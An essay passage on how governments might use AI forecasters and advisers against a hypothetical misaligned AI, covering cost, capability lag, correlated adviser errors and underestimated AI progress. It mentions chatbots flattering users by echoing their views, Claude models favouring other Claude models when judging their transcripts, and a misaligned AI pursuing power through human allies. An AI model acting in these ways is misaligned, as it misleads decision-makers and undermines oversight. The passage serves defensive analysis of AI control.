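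Good advice has become cheap. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) describes an $8 forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A small regulator could buy 100 of these for $800, whereas a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The misaligned AI's advantage in speed and knowledge would shrink if its opponents used such tools.

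Governments might still have to use older AI systems. Alexander estimates that bots improve by about 0.9 points a month on a scale where the best AI forecaster scored about 30 in the summer of 2026 and professional forecasters scored about 35. A government whose systems were six months behind would be about 5.4 points behind, roughly the gap between the best bot and the professionals that summer. If forecasting is a fair guide to other political skills, that handicap would be noticeable but probably not decisive. The gap would be larger if a company kept its best models for itself and one of them was the misaligned AI.

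It is uncertain how much humans would add to a team with a very capable AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, probably because the humans would have nothing to contribute. In politics, humans cannot be left out, because the law gives votes and powers to people. This slows down the AI's opponents and also the AI itself, which has to work through human allies who argue, hesitate and are sometimes unavailable.

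An adviser also has to be honest with people who may not want honesty. Alexander complains that chatbots sometimes work out a user's opinion and repeat it. A minister whose district depends on the suspect AI's owner could get back a well-written restatement of their own view. An adviser may also be biased in the suspect's favour, as some Claude models were when judging transcripts of other Claude models.

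The worst case for the defenders is that all their advisers have the same flaw. Suppose a government consults five AIs, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a sign that another system is misaligned. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. But if half of each adviser's misses come from a cause they all share, such as the same training data, the chance is about 1 in 10. A sixth adviser with the same background would hardly help. When Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether Americans would have half as many colds by 2040, they gave similar answers, 7 and 8.8 percent. Their agreement is reassuring if they reason independently, but less so if both run on similar models.

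Human and AI forecasters already show one shared flaw in their forecasts about AI. Alexander writes that the best of both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, and it solved one of these famous mathematics problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had. In the delay model, this mistake could be fatal. If advisers told a government that the AI's strength doubled every 12 months when it doubled every 6, the government would think it had 96 months when it had 32.

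Governments could reduce this danger by using AI advisers from different developers, testing them on cases with known answers, and paying some human experts to work without them. They could also limit what depends on the advice. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), people who strongly disagree about AI's future capabilities agree that governments should prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own. That rule would help whether or not AI becomes an exceptional strategist.

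People may also ignore good advice. Alexander and his allies had been working towards a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on data centres. When he asked the two AI forecasters about it, they put its chances at 1 and 2.2 percent. He was dismayed, but decided that such systems are not good at this kind of question, and kept his hopes. A minister told that a popular AI was probably misaligned could dismiss the warning for the same reason.
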